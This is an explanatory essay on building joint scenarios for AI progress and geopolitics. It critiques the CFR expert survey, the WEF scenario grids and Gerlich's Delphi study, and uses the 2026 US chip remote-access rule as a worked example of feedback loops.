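# Building future scenarios in which AI and geopolitics affect each other

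## What it means to model AI and geopolitics together

Scenario building means describing several ways events could unfold, so that people can prepare for more than the one they expect. American military planners developed it in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it well known in the 1970s. More recently, governments, think tanks and forecasting groups have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The pace of AI progress and the actions of governments depend partly on each other. A team that writes separate projections for AI and for relations between the United States and China, then lays them side by side, ignores this dependence. Modeling the two together takes more work and gives different answers.

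A *scenario* describes a course of events or a future state, presented as possible but not necessarily likely. A *scenario set* is the group of scenarios that a project publishes together to cover the range of futures it considers. A *forecast* is the stronger claim that something will happen, usually given with a probability and a date so that people can check it afterwards. A forecaster can attach a probability to a whole scenario, but many scenario authors decline to.

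Scenarios consist of variables and their states. A *variable*, which some projects call a driver, parameter or descriptor, is a factor that can turn out in more than one way, such as the pace of AI progress. A *state* is one of the values a variable can take, such as "fast" or "slow". Two variables are *interdependent* when the state of one changes how likely the states of the other are, in one or both directions. A scenario is *consistent* when its states do not contradict one another under the assumed links between variables.

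### What goes wrong when the projections are separate

Some illustrative numbers show the problem. Suppose fast AI progress has a probability of 0.5, and so does an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose instead that escalation has a probability of 0.8 if AI is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Escalation overall still has a probability of 0.5 (that is, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), but the combinations look quite different:

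| Combination (illustrative) | Independent | Interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, escalating rivalry | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fast AI, no escalation | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Slow AI, escalating rivalry | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Slow AI, no escalation | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The separate probabilities of fast AI and escalation are unchanged, so an AI forecaster and a China specialist who were each perfectly calibrated on their own subject would have nothing to correct. But someone who multiplied their estimates as if the two were independent would think fast AI in a calm world two and a half times as likely as it is, and would prepare too little for fast AI combined with escalation.

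The table doesn't show why fast AI and rivalry go together. Fast AI may cause rivalry by making governments afraid of falling behind, and rivalry may cause fast AI by loosening budgets and rules. Both can happen at once, making the influence mutual. A shared cause may also drive both. For example, a leap in chip manufacturing could speed up AI and make the places where the chips come from worth fighting over. If a shared cause is present half the time, and each outcome is about 89% likely when it is present and 11% likely when it is absent, the result matches the right-hand column almost exactly, with no influence between AI and rivalry.

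The difference affects what a policy would achieve. Suppose a treaty reliably prevents escalation. If influence runs only from AI to rivalry, the treaty leaves the probability of fast AI at 0.5. If it runs only from rivalry to AI, the probability drops to 0.2. If the two share a cause but don't influence each other, the probability stays at 0.5, and slowing AI would not reduce the rivalry either. With mutual influence, the table doesn't give a single answer, because the treaty slows AI, slower AI eases the pressure on the treaty, and the cycle repeats. A model of that case has to include time.

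### One loop, traced through the chip rule of November 2026

A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to the variable it started from. A reinforcing loop amplifies the first change, and a counteracting loop works against it. Many writers, including the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), call counteracting loops "balancing." The institute advised developers to draw an AI system together with its surroundings and mark both kinds of loop. A loop is counteracting if it has an odd number of links in which more of one thing produces *less* of the next, and reinforcing if it has an even number of such links or none.

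The contest over AI chips is a recent real-world example. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has widened its restrictions on advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, the restrictions have widened "in fits and starts" but in one clear direction. The briefing describes them as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, which has both military and civilian uses. This is the first half of the loop, in which AI progress raises the perceived stakes and a government restricts chips.

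Chinese companies could not freely import the best Nvidia processors, so they rented processors in other countries' data centres. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that overseas centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. It also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this rented capacity would nearly triple during 2027, from the equivalent of roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.8 million.

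Washington tried to close that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule is meant to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on US chips. According to Morrison Foerster, centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences because US officials see a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, though there is an exception for qualifying American companies.

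AI progress was only part of the cause of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to AI technology. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites rapid advances in cloud computing and AI infrastructure, which have made remote access easier ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. No model of AI and geopolitics would have had a variable for that scandal. The long trend made such a rule likely at some point, and the scandal may well have determined the month it was issued.

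Restrictions can then slow AI development in the restricted country. Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese AI laboratories, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This gives scenario writers a rare numerical estimate of the effect, a drop from two major releases a year to one or fewer. However, the estimate is a company's expectation about a worst case, reported a week after the rule took effect, and not a measured result. Larger firms also expect delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access "sets everyone back in China", as Kok and colleagues report.

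The rule in turn drew a response from China. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation. Beijing had leverage through its mineral exports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls".

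A spiral is a reinforcing loop, in which each increase leads to another. Tighter controls bring countermeasures, which raise alarm in Washington, which leads to even tighter controls. The same events also contain a counteracting loop. Faster Chinese AI progress raises alarm in Washington, which leads to tighter controls, and if those controls work, they slow Chinese AI progress again.

Chinese developers practise *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that the spread of this practice could undercut the chip curbs. American companies have responded with safeguards, which The Business Times reports had already helped to delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, a Chinese laboratory, before the rule could have had much effect. So if Chinese releases slow in 2027, the slowdown should not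 be credited entirely to the rule.

The shortage of chips also gives Chinese firms a reason to build their own, which eventually eases the shortage. Investors expect this to happen, and shares in the Chinese AI chip supply chain surged in the days before 1 December, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. But Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's top chipmaker, already runs at 98% of capacity, and that buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. The rule can reduce supply within months, while replacing the lost chips may take years. Scenarios ending in 2027 and 2032 could therefore correctly lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

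Diplomacy also dampens the spiral. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm words, a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and an unresolved chip dispute. The more an escalation threatens both economies, the stronger the leaders' motive to contain it. Two weeks of news cannot show whether that motive is stronger than the pressure to escalate, so a modeller has to assume an answer and should state that assumption.

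### Maps, and what each added variable costs

The easiest way to write such assumptions down is in a verbal map, which is a list of variables with a note under each on which others it affects and how. A map for AI might have eleven variables. Four concern the technology itself: what AI systems can do, how well their developers can keep them under control, how well the systems' goals match what the developers intended (alignment), and how well anyone can see what happens inside them. The other seven are computing power, security, access to the best models, regulation, public opinion, AI incidents and geopolitics.

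Geopolitics is part of several feedback loops, some longer than others. Geopolitics and regulation affect each other directly. Governments in an arms race may avoid rules that would slow their own laboratories, or may take the laboratories over, and export controls in turn change who is ahead in the race. The loop through computing power has one more step. A state under pressure may pool its chips in a single national project, more chips lead to more capable AI, and AI with military uses intensifies the race. Geopolitics affects access through regulation, since rivalry leads governments to limit who may use the strongest models. Access then affects geopolitics, because relations between countries depend on how many of them have such models.

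A verbal map doesn't show how strong each effect is, when it happens or, in some cases, even its direction. More capable AI can intensify an arms race or frighten governments into talks, and a single arrow from "capabilities" to "geopolitics" covers both. Some researchers describe this difficulty by calling the whole arrangement a complex adaptive system, meaning one whose parts keep adjusting to each other, but the term doesn't resolve it.

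More precision means more work, and the work grows quickly. With *n* variables of two states each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of states and *n*(*n* − 1) directed links, since each variable may affect every other:

| Two-state variables | Combinations | Directed links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 |
| 9 | 512 | 72 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 110 |

If a room of experts discusses each link for ten minutes, an illustrative and optimistic figure, five variables take a little over three hours and nine take twelve. Nine variables with two states each also produce 512 combinations, too many to write a story for each. The team must therefore discard most of them, for instance by scoring the links and keeping only the combinations whose states support one another. With three states per variable, there would be 19,683 combinations.

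Even a model that links every pair of variables can miss interactions among three. For example, how far the chip rule slows Chinese AI depends on whether American companies also manage to stop distillation. Two separate arrows to "Chinese AI progress", one from the chip rule and one from distillation, do not show that dependence.

### Realistic and robust

People who call a scenario realistic may mean that each condition it describes is plausible on its own, that the conditions are consistent with each other (a harder test), or that a believable path leads to them from the present. A scenario in which Chinese firms replace all their rented computing power with domestically made chips by spring 2027 fails the last test because of the order backlogs at chip factories, even though its end state contains no contradiction.

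Or they may mean that it is vivid. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Ten independent details that each have a 90% chance of being right are all right together only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰, again illustrative). If the details tend to occur together, their joint probability is somewhat higher than this multiplication gives, but the longer story is still never more probable than the shorter one it contains.

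*Robustness* is a property of a policy that does acceptably across the whole scenario set, or of a finding that survives changes in the assumptions. In the illustrative table above, a policy that works only when AI is fast and relations stay calm is risky, and how risky depends heavily on which column is right. An emergency line between the two governments might be worth having in all four rows, and if so, they could install it without first settling the probabilities. The figure of 0.40 is a fragile finding because it falls to 0.35 if 0.8 and 0.2 are replaced with 0.7 and 0.3. The claim that multiplying the separate probabilities understates the chance of fast AI with escalation is more robust, since it holds whenever fast AI makes escalation more likely at all. Both kinds of robustness are relative to the scenarios and assumptions considered, so a policy that does well in all four scenarios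 may still fail in one that was left out.

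## Two variables on a grid: the Council on Foreign Relations survey and the World Economic Forum scenarios

The simplest way to combine AI and geopolitics is to use one variable for each, with two possible states per variable. This gives four combinations, few enough to write a story for each. They form a *two-axis grid*, or 2×2 matrix, in which each variable is an axis with its two states at the ends, and each quarter of the square is a scenario.

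UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, publishes instructions for building a scenario grid. A team lists the forces that could change its field and rates each from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty. It picks two with high impact and low certainty, names clear extremes for each, and describes the world in each corner of the grid, using the remaining forces as background. In UNDP's example, the axes are the pace of technological adoption and social cohesion. Fast adoption leads to an inclusive digital society if cohesion is high, and to a technological elite among marginalized communities if it is low.

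Pierre Wack created the technique at Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* popularized it in 1991. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, catalogued 23 variations of scenario technique and regretted that most practitioners did not know there was more than one. Speed is a large part of the grid's appeal. *Scenarios*, a British government worksheet for policymakers, sets aside 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes, after an earlier workshop on the driving forces. The grid also produces four scenarios with memorable names, which are easy to debate in a meeting.

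UNDP also says the two forces should be independent of each other, which is a problem for this subject. In the same instructions, UNDP tells teams to look for forces with "cascading effects" on others, since those tend to have the most impact. AI and geopolitics clearly have a large impact, but they are not independent, because their cascading effects include effects on each other.

### Who will build frontier AI, and under what rules

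In July 2026, Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which reports a survey built around such a grid. CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June. 237 respondents answered every section and 119 answered only the first two.

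The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, opens with two sliders about the world in 2035. The first covers how many actors will be able to build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens. The second covers how unified AI governance will be, from common, enforced rules in all major countries to a separate, competing framework in each. Together they give four scenarios. If capability is concentrated in a few actors, CFR calls the world Contested Hegemony when governance is fragmented and Regulated Bipolarity when it is coherent. If capability is diffused among many, fragmented rules give Fragmented Multipolarity and coherent ones give Inclusive Governance. Neither slider measures how capable AI will be. CFR told respondents only that the frontier would have "advanced considerably", so they may have pictured anything from somewhat better chatbots to machines that outthink governments.

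More than 80% of respondents scored governance coherence below 50 out of 100, and 52% scored it below 30. The median was 29, which suggests weak coordination rather than none.

Respondents split on capabilities, with about 46% expecting concentration and 54% diffusion. Only 10% placed the slider between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal offer two possible explanations. Respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold, that is, whether more computing power, data and model size will keep bringing regular gains in performance. If the laws hold, frontier AI stays expensive and few can build it. Or respondents may understand "diffusion" differently. A shorter CFR summary released the same day gives only the first explanation, but the second is also plausible because the slider has labels only at its ends, so someone who expects eight frontier developers has to guess where eight belongs.

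The narrow majority for diffusion also depends on who answered. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 32% expected concentration, against 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, by these figures, about 57% of respondents expect concentration, which reverses the headline result. The sample also leans heavily towards North America, where 84% of the roughly 230 people who gave their details worked. About seven people worked in East Asia and the Pacific, and at most two in each of sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. Brandt and Segal describe the results as expert expectations, not as a representative sample of the wider public, but they are closer to the expectations of CFR's own circle. Of the respondents, 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, and 39% said the same of AI's technical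 side.

CFR then listed seven events and asked how much each would shift the respondent's estimates, on both axes, if it happened within three years. Majorities of more than 60% thought that nationalizing a leading laboratory would concentrate capabilities. More than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread them, and as many said so of a coalition of Global South states building shared computing power. For the other four events Brandt and Segal report effects on both axes:

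| Event | Effect on frontier capabilities | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | More concentrated (over 60%) | More coherent (over 70%) |
| Binding international treaty | More concentrated (43%) | More coherent (over 70%) |
| US–China conflict | More concentrated (53%) | More fragmented (53%) |
| Large protests against AI | Minimal (54%) | More coherent (44%) |

The treaty affects governance almost by definition. Its effect on capabilities surprised Brandt and Segal, who guess that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, where treaties kept the number of nuclear powers small.

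These answers show more about how the two axes depend on each other than the sliders do. An accident would push the world towards Regulated Bipolarity, where concentration goes with coherent rules, and a conflict would push it towards Contested Hegemony, where concentration goes with fragmented rules. Neither axis covers relations between Washington and Beijing, yet respondents expect a conflict between the two to move both axes, and they most often named a US–China agreement as the most likely origin of a binding global framework. US–China relations may be driving both variables on the grid.

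The percentages count opinions about each effect separately, so respondents who held one majority opinion did not necessarily hold the other. At least 30% of respondents must have given both majority answers about an accident, but for a conflict the overlap could be as low as 6%. CFR also asked what each event would do if it occurred, not how likely it was. Yet its summary reports that more than 70% called an accident "the most likely trigger for change", a stronger claim than the question supports.

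### What a scatter of opinions could reveal

Brandt and Segal plot the slider answers on the grid in an interactive chart. If the two answers were unrelated, people who foresee coherent governance would be as likely to expect concentration as people who foresee fragmentation. If they were related, the points would cluster in two opposite corners.

The written analysis discusses each axis separately. It doesn't give the correlation between them or the share of answers in each world, and the totals for each axis are consistent with a wide range of shares. The following illustrative figures treat "more than 80%" as exactly 80% and assume that nobody chose the exact midpoint.

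| World | Lowest possible share | Share if the answers are unrelated | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested Hegemony | 26% | 37% | 46% |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | 34% | 43% | 54% |
| Regulated Bipolarity | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| Inclusive Governance | 0% | 11% | 20% |

So either of the two fragmented worlds could have more respondents than the other, and either coherent world could have none. Publishing the number of respondents in each of the four worlds would settle this. Anyone estimating those numbers from the chart would need to check which way the axes run, because CFR reversed some scales for readability after collecting the answers, and reversing one axis turns a positive correlation into a negative one.

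Even a perfect correlation would not show that one variable affects the other. Each respondent gives one best guess per axis, so the scatter shows how respondents' guesses differ, not whether any respondent thinks one variable affects the other. For example, every expert could believe that concentration makes common rules easier, because two or three governments can reach a deal more easily than thirty. If they all also made the same two best guesses, their points would coincide and the chart would show no correlation.

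It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from correlated answers that respondents think one variable influences the other. At the survey's rates, 32 of 100 respondents aged 65 and over would expect concentration, as would 57 of 100 younger ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 of the older group and 10 of the younger expect coherent governance, and that the two answers are unrelated within each group. When the groups are pooled, 38% of those who expect coherent governance also expect concentration, against 46% of those who expect fragmentation. Age accounts for the whole difference, and nobody in the example believes that either variable influences the other.

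The survey could have measured the dependence more directly by also asking how coherent governance will be if only two or three actors can build frontier AI, and how coherent it will be if dozens can. The difference between a respondent's two answers would show how much that respondent thinks the coherence of governance depends on the number of actors, though this would still be opinion.

### Geopolitics and technology adoption in 2030

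In the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), a white paper for business leaders, one axis runs from a stable, rules-based world to a volatile and fragmented one. The other runs from "fast and widespread" adoption of technology to "slow and concentrated" adoption. The Forum supports its choice of these trends with a poll of chief strategy officers. Of the 25 who answered, 18 named the commercialization of AI and other emerging technologies, and 13 named geoeconomic fragmentation. Six months earlier, the Forum had published another four scenarios for 2030, on competitiveness, which combined geopolitical volatility with the strictness of regulation (Shine and Karunska, 2025). Both grids use geopolitical volatility as one axis, while the other axis depends on the question a team wants to ask.

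In Digitalized Order, a stable world with fast adoption, a "grand bargain" between the United States and China stops their trade wars from escalating, and global growth passes 4% a year, against a baseline of 3.2%. In Cautious Stability, a stable world with slow adoption, an AI bubble bursts and growth stays around 2–3%. In Tech-based Survival, adoption is fast inside rival blocs, growth is brittle, and energy prices surge. In Geotech Spheres, a volatile world with slow adoption, inflation reaches double digits and growth stalls or turns negative. The Forum describes the direction of its economic indicators as illustrative.

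The Forum's scenarios rely on links between the two axes that the grid does not contain. In Digitalized Order, renewed stability helps technology spread. In Cautious Stability, the influence runs the other way, as slow adoption eases competition between blocs. The links in the two volatile scenarios are harder to reconcile. In Tech-based Survival, conflict speeds up adoption because governments back strategic technologies and companies automate to offset the cost of disruption. In Geotech Spheres, conflict slows adoption because governments restrict access to key technologies and a weak economy leaves companies unable to invest.

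Both effects are plausible, and both could operate at once. But a reader who wants to know whether a trade war in 2027 would speed up or slow down the use of AI finds opposite answers in different corners of the grid. Each corner gets equal space and its story only has to make sense on its own, so the format doesn't require a judgment about which effect is stronger, or under what conditions.

The Forum's technology axis also combines speed and breadth of adoption, so it has no place for adoption that is fast but concentrated. None of the scenarios describes a world in which a few giant companies automate most of their work by 2030 while everyone else falls behind. That world resembles the concentrated half of CFR's grid, although CFR asked who can build frontier AI and the Forum asked who uses technology. Bishop and colleagues call it "devilishly hard" to capture the future's uncertainties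 in two dimensions. Some teams cope by combining two variables in one axis. Methods with more variables avoid this but take more work.

### The case for ignoring likelihood

Defenders of the grid can answer these criticisms by pointing to its purpose, which the Forum says is "not to predict" but to give leaders a framework for testing their assumptions. They can argue that treating the scenarios equally is an advantage, because a team that weighted them by probability would spend its time on the future it already expects.

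CFR's results give the argument some support. More than 80% of respondents expect fragmented governance, so a planner who followed the majority would pay little attention to the two coherent worlds. Yet more than 70% of the same respondents think a serious accident would push governance towards coherence. Such an accident could quickly make those two worlds the relevant ones, and a company or ministry that had already thought about them would be better prepared.

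The defence assumes that participants know they are doing an exercise. For *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) spent two years observing professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute. They found that the futurists had three different understandings of what the axes were for, and that the axes did not bring people's perspectives together as advocates of the technique often promise. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) likewise found differing interpretations even within a single school of scenario planning, and argue that the method is harder than it looks. It is an understandable mistake to read four equal squares as four equally likely scenarios.

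Likelihood also matters when someone has to decide whether to spend money. The Forum proposes nine "no-regret" moves, meant to be robust across all four futures, and one is to invest in adopting and scaling emerging technologies. In Cautious Stability, however, the Forum lists falling returns on AI investment among the top risks, and many companies are absorbing the cost of technology that never paid off. A business that followed the advice could well regret it in that world, and whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely slow adoption is.

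## An expert panel on AI and geopolitics to 2040: Gerlich's study

Each of the two grids covers only two variables and gives no probabilities. A panel of experts can estimate probabilities for many more variables. In *Brace for Impact* (2024), Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School, near Zurich, asked 30 specialists how AI and geopolitics would shape the world between 2025 and 2040. He argues that the two "do not operate in isolation" and that recognising their interdependence makes scenarios "more robust and realistic". This is a fair claim about method, but the published study contains little of that interdependence.

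### Complex adaptive systems

Gerlich borrows his framework from research on *complex adaptive systems* at the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for the study of complexity. The parts of such a system keep adjusting to one another, as traders do in a market. A small change in one part, such as AI policy, can have large and unpredictable effects on another, such as relations between states. Gerlich also describes a loop in which advances in AI shift the balance of power between countries, and that shift changes the pace and direction of AI development.

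To reflect this, a model would need actors that learn, in addition to two-way influence and the passage of time. A government that has watched one set of export controls fail will write the next set differently. The model would also need some effects that are out of proportion to their causes, such as unrest that stays mild until unemployment passes a threshold and then spreads quickly. The order of events would have to matter too, because a treaty signed before an arms race may work differently from one signed during it.

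Two-way influence alone changes a model's results a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 points of extra AI investment add 5 points of rivalry, and every 5 points of rivalry add 4 points of investment. In a one-way model, a 10-point rise in investment raises rivalry by 5 points and has no further effect. In a two-way model, those 5 points of rivalry add 4 more points of investment, which add 2 more of rivalry, and so on. In total, investment rises by almost 17 points and rivalry by just over 8. If 5 points of rivalry added 10 points of investment instead, both would keep rising without limit. Even this two-way model is not a complex adaptive system, because it has no actors that learn.

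### From 1,947 factors to a simulation

Gerlich gathered the specialists' views with a *Delphi panel*, in which experts answer questions in several rounds, see summaries of the group's answers and may revise their own. The technique originated in the late 1940s at RAND, an American research institute. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define it by anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a statistical average as the final answer. Anonymity lets panellists change their minds without embarrassment and makes it harder for a senior or stubborn member to dominate.

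Gerlich's panellists came from organisations including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, the University of Cambridge, the World Bank and the United Nations. Their answers to open questions in the first round produced 1,947 "sub-factors", which would have about 3.8 million possible directed links between them. At the earlier rate of ten minutes a link, covering them all would take 72 years of continuous discussion.

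The research team condensed the list into themes and draft scenarios, which the panel assessed for probability and impact in the second round. In the third round, they reviewed the most significant scenarios and confirmed or adjusted their views. Gerlich doesn't explain which factors the team dropped or merged, or why, although those choices probably shaped the results as much as anything the experts said later.

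The team then built a scenario matrix, a version of the grid described earlier. Gerlich's examples of its axes are the rate of AI adoption, the strength of international regulation and the stability of alliances. Three axes with two states each would give eight scenarios. The team wrote a narrative for each scenario and sent the narratives back to the panel to check.

The last step was a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which estimates how likely different outcomes are when the inputs are uncertain. The modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, meaning a range of possible values and how likely each is. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs end in a recession, the model's estimated probability of a recession is 30%.

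A simulation can also give wrong results if it treats linked variables as independent. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not correct this error. For illustration, suppose a crisis requires both unusually fast AI adoption and unusually low geopolitical stability, and each has a probability of 0.2. With independent draws, about 400 of 10,000 runs end in a crisis. If fast adoption raises the probability of low stability to 0.6, about 1,200 do.

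Gerlich lists AI adoption, geopolitical stability, economic growth and the effects of regulation among the uncertain variables, and reports running thousands of iterations. The article doesn't give the variables' distributions, any correlations between them, or the rules that turned a set of draws into an outcome such as unemployment. It also doesn't present the separate scenarios of the matrix. Gerlich offers supporting data on request. The business school's web page, *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025), is a summary and doesn't supply these missing details.

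### The results

The article does give several dozen probabilities. These are the main ones:

| Outcome by 2040 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI changes too fast for governments to regulate it | 100% |
| AI and quantum computing increase security risks | 100% |
| AI raises unemployment to 40–50% | 90% |
| Governments cannot manage the consequences of that unemployment | 90% |
| Israel's foreign policy and regional conflicts raise the risk of war | 75% |
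| The Russia–Ukraine war expands | 70% |
| Nationalist movements grow | 70% |
| China's strategy raises the risk of conflict | 70% |
| Pressure from unemployment leads to unrest, which might spread abroad | 65% |
| AI helps to solve environmental problems | 60% |
| Governments are ready for all this | 10% (10–15% in one passage) |

The unemployment forecast is startling, given that unemployment in the United States peaked at around 25% in the Great Depression. Gerlich's figure also puts 90% of the probability within a range of ten percentage points, up to 16 years ahead, and Rowe and Wright warn that people who estimate ranges tend to make them too narrow. In support, Gerlich cites a McKinsey estimate that machines could do nearly a third of the activities in 60% of occupations. If all occupations were the same size, that would be about a fifth of all work, plus whatever machines could do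 in the remaining occupations, and automating part of a job doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

The article doesn't specify which countries the figure covers, so nobody could check it conclusively in 2040. A digest by the think tank TRENDS (2025) also misreported the unemployment rate of 40–50% as 40–50% "of the population unemployed". An unemployment rate is a share of the labour force, meaning people who have work or are looking for it. In a country where half the population is in the labour force, a rate of 45% means that 22.5% of the population is unemployed.

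The two results at 100% are hard to reconcile with the matrix, whose axes are supposed to be uncertain. One axis is the strength of international regulation, and if governments are certain to fall behind AI, it is unclear what the scenarios with strong regulation describe. They may describe rules that are strong but still too slow, though readers would need the narratives to know.

Most of the geopolitical probabilities are exactly 70%, for events as different as a wider war in Europe and anxiety about dependence on China. Nearly all the figures in the article are multiples of five, so they look more like experts' estimates than the output of a simulation, though Gerlich doesn't label which figures came from which source.

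### Two chains with few links between them

Gerlich reports the results as two impact chains, one for AI and one for geopolitics, each with its own diagram. The text includes a few links from AI to conflict. Mass unemployment can cause unrest that spreads across borders. AI and quantum computing can make security systems more vulnerable (60% probability), which may also lead to international conflict.

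The geopolitical chain starts with nationalism, Russia, Israel and China, and leads to anxiety, economic harm, further conflict and less attention to sustainability. The text reports no effect of these on AI. It doesn't describe a wider war increasing military spending on AI, or rivalry with China restricting the supply of chips, although Washington had been restricting advanced chips for almost two years when the article appeared. Gerlich justifies the framework with a loop between AI and geopolitics, but the results leave out the effect of geopolitics on AI.

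The study also omits some links from AI to geopolitics. Gerlich cites research that identifies economic insecurity as a driver of nationalism, and unemployment of 40–50% would mean economic insecurity on a huge scale. Yet the study gives nationalism a separate figure of 70%, without indicating how much of it depends on the unemployment.

Some chains also lead to the same outcome, but their probabilities aren't combined. For example, the probability that governments neglect sustainability is 75% because of unemployment, 75% because AI changes so fast, and 60% because of nationalism. If these are the chances that three independent causes each produce this result, the overall probability is 1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.4), or 97.5%. If they are three estimates of the overall probability, they contradict each other.

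*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a Stanford study of catastrophes up to 2075, is much more explicit about such combinations. It converts five narratives, including runaway AI and a world war, into changes in 19 indicators, such as trade as a share of GDP, and then combines the shocks. A "high" impact means a 50% change in an indicator's annual growth rate. In the model, the world recovers within 25 years from any single catastrophe, but three to five together, with a modest interaction effect, put humanity on a path towards extinction. This result depends heavily on the assumed interaction, which may well be wrong, but readers can see the assumption and challenge it.

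### What a 65% chance of unrest could mean

Gerlich gives a 65% probability that pressures from unemployment "could lead to increased social unrest, which might escalate into external conflicts". He gives no separate probability for the escalation, so 65% is not the chance of a war. Even as a probability of unrest, the figure can be read in at least two ways.

The 0.65 probability of unrest may be *conditional*, the chance of unrest given that mass unemployment has happened. Gerlich calls the pressures "resulting", which suggests this reading. Mass unemployment has a probability of 0.9, so the chance of both would be 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The 0.65 may instead be *unconditional*, the chance of unrest whatever happens to employment. The chance of both would then be between 0.55 and 0.65. The lower limit is 0.55 because mass unemployment has a 0.10 chance of not happening, so unrest without it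 can have a probability of at most 0.10.

A gap between 0.55 and 0.65 may seem harmless, but it grows as the chain gets longer. The following illustrative calculation adds three more of Gerlich's outcomes, one at a time:

| Outcomes that all happen | Each conditional on all those before it | All unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment and unrest | 0.585 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| … and governments cannot cope | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
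| … and they neglect sustainability | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| … and depression and other mental illness increase | 0.32 | 0 to 0.65 |

If the figures for the five outcomes are unconditional, the whole chain could be impossible or more likely than not. On an intermediate reading, the four later outcomes each depend on unemployment but not necessarily on one another, and the probability of all five is between 0.09 and 0.585.

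The ambiguity is worse for a government that hopes to prevent unrest by protecting jobs, because the government needs to know how likely unrest is *without* mass unemployment. If the 65% is conditional on mass unemployment, it doesn't cover that case. If it is unconditional, the probability of unrest without mass unemployment could be anything from 0, if unrest occurs only alongside mass unemployment, to 1, if unrest is certain in the tenth of futures that avoid it. Either way, the government can't tell whether protecting jobs would help.

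Gerlich may have multiplied two other probabilities to get the 54% probability that medical advances widen inequalities in access to care. It is almost the only figure in the article that isn't a multiple of five, and it equals the product of the two probabilities reported just before it: 90% for rapid progress in medicine and technology, and 60% for better healthcare as a result. If so, 54% is a joint probability, but it appears in the same list as figures that may be conditional, with nothing to distinguish them.

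### What agreement among experts establishes

The Delphi technique has a respectable record. In the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi groups made better judgments than the average of people who never interacted, by 12 studies to two, and than ordinary meetings, by five to one. However, only five of those 12 studies found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of consulting a group. Many of the experiments also used students, or questions about facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, which are very different from forecasts for 2040.

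Rowe and Wright also cite an experiment in which repeated rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. Nearly all of Gerlich's probabilities are estimates of whether something will happen.

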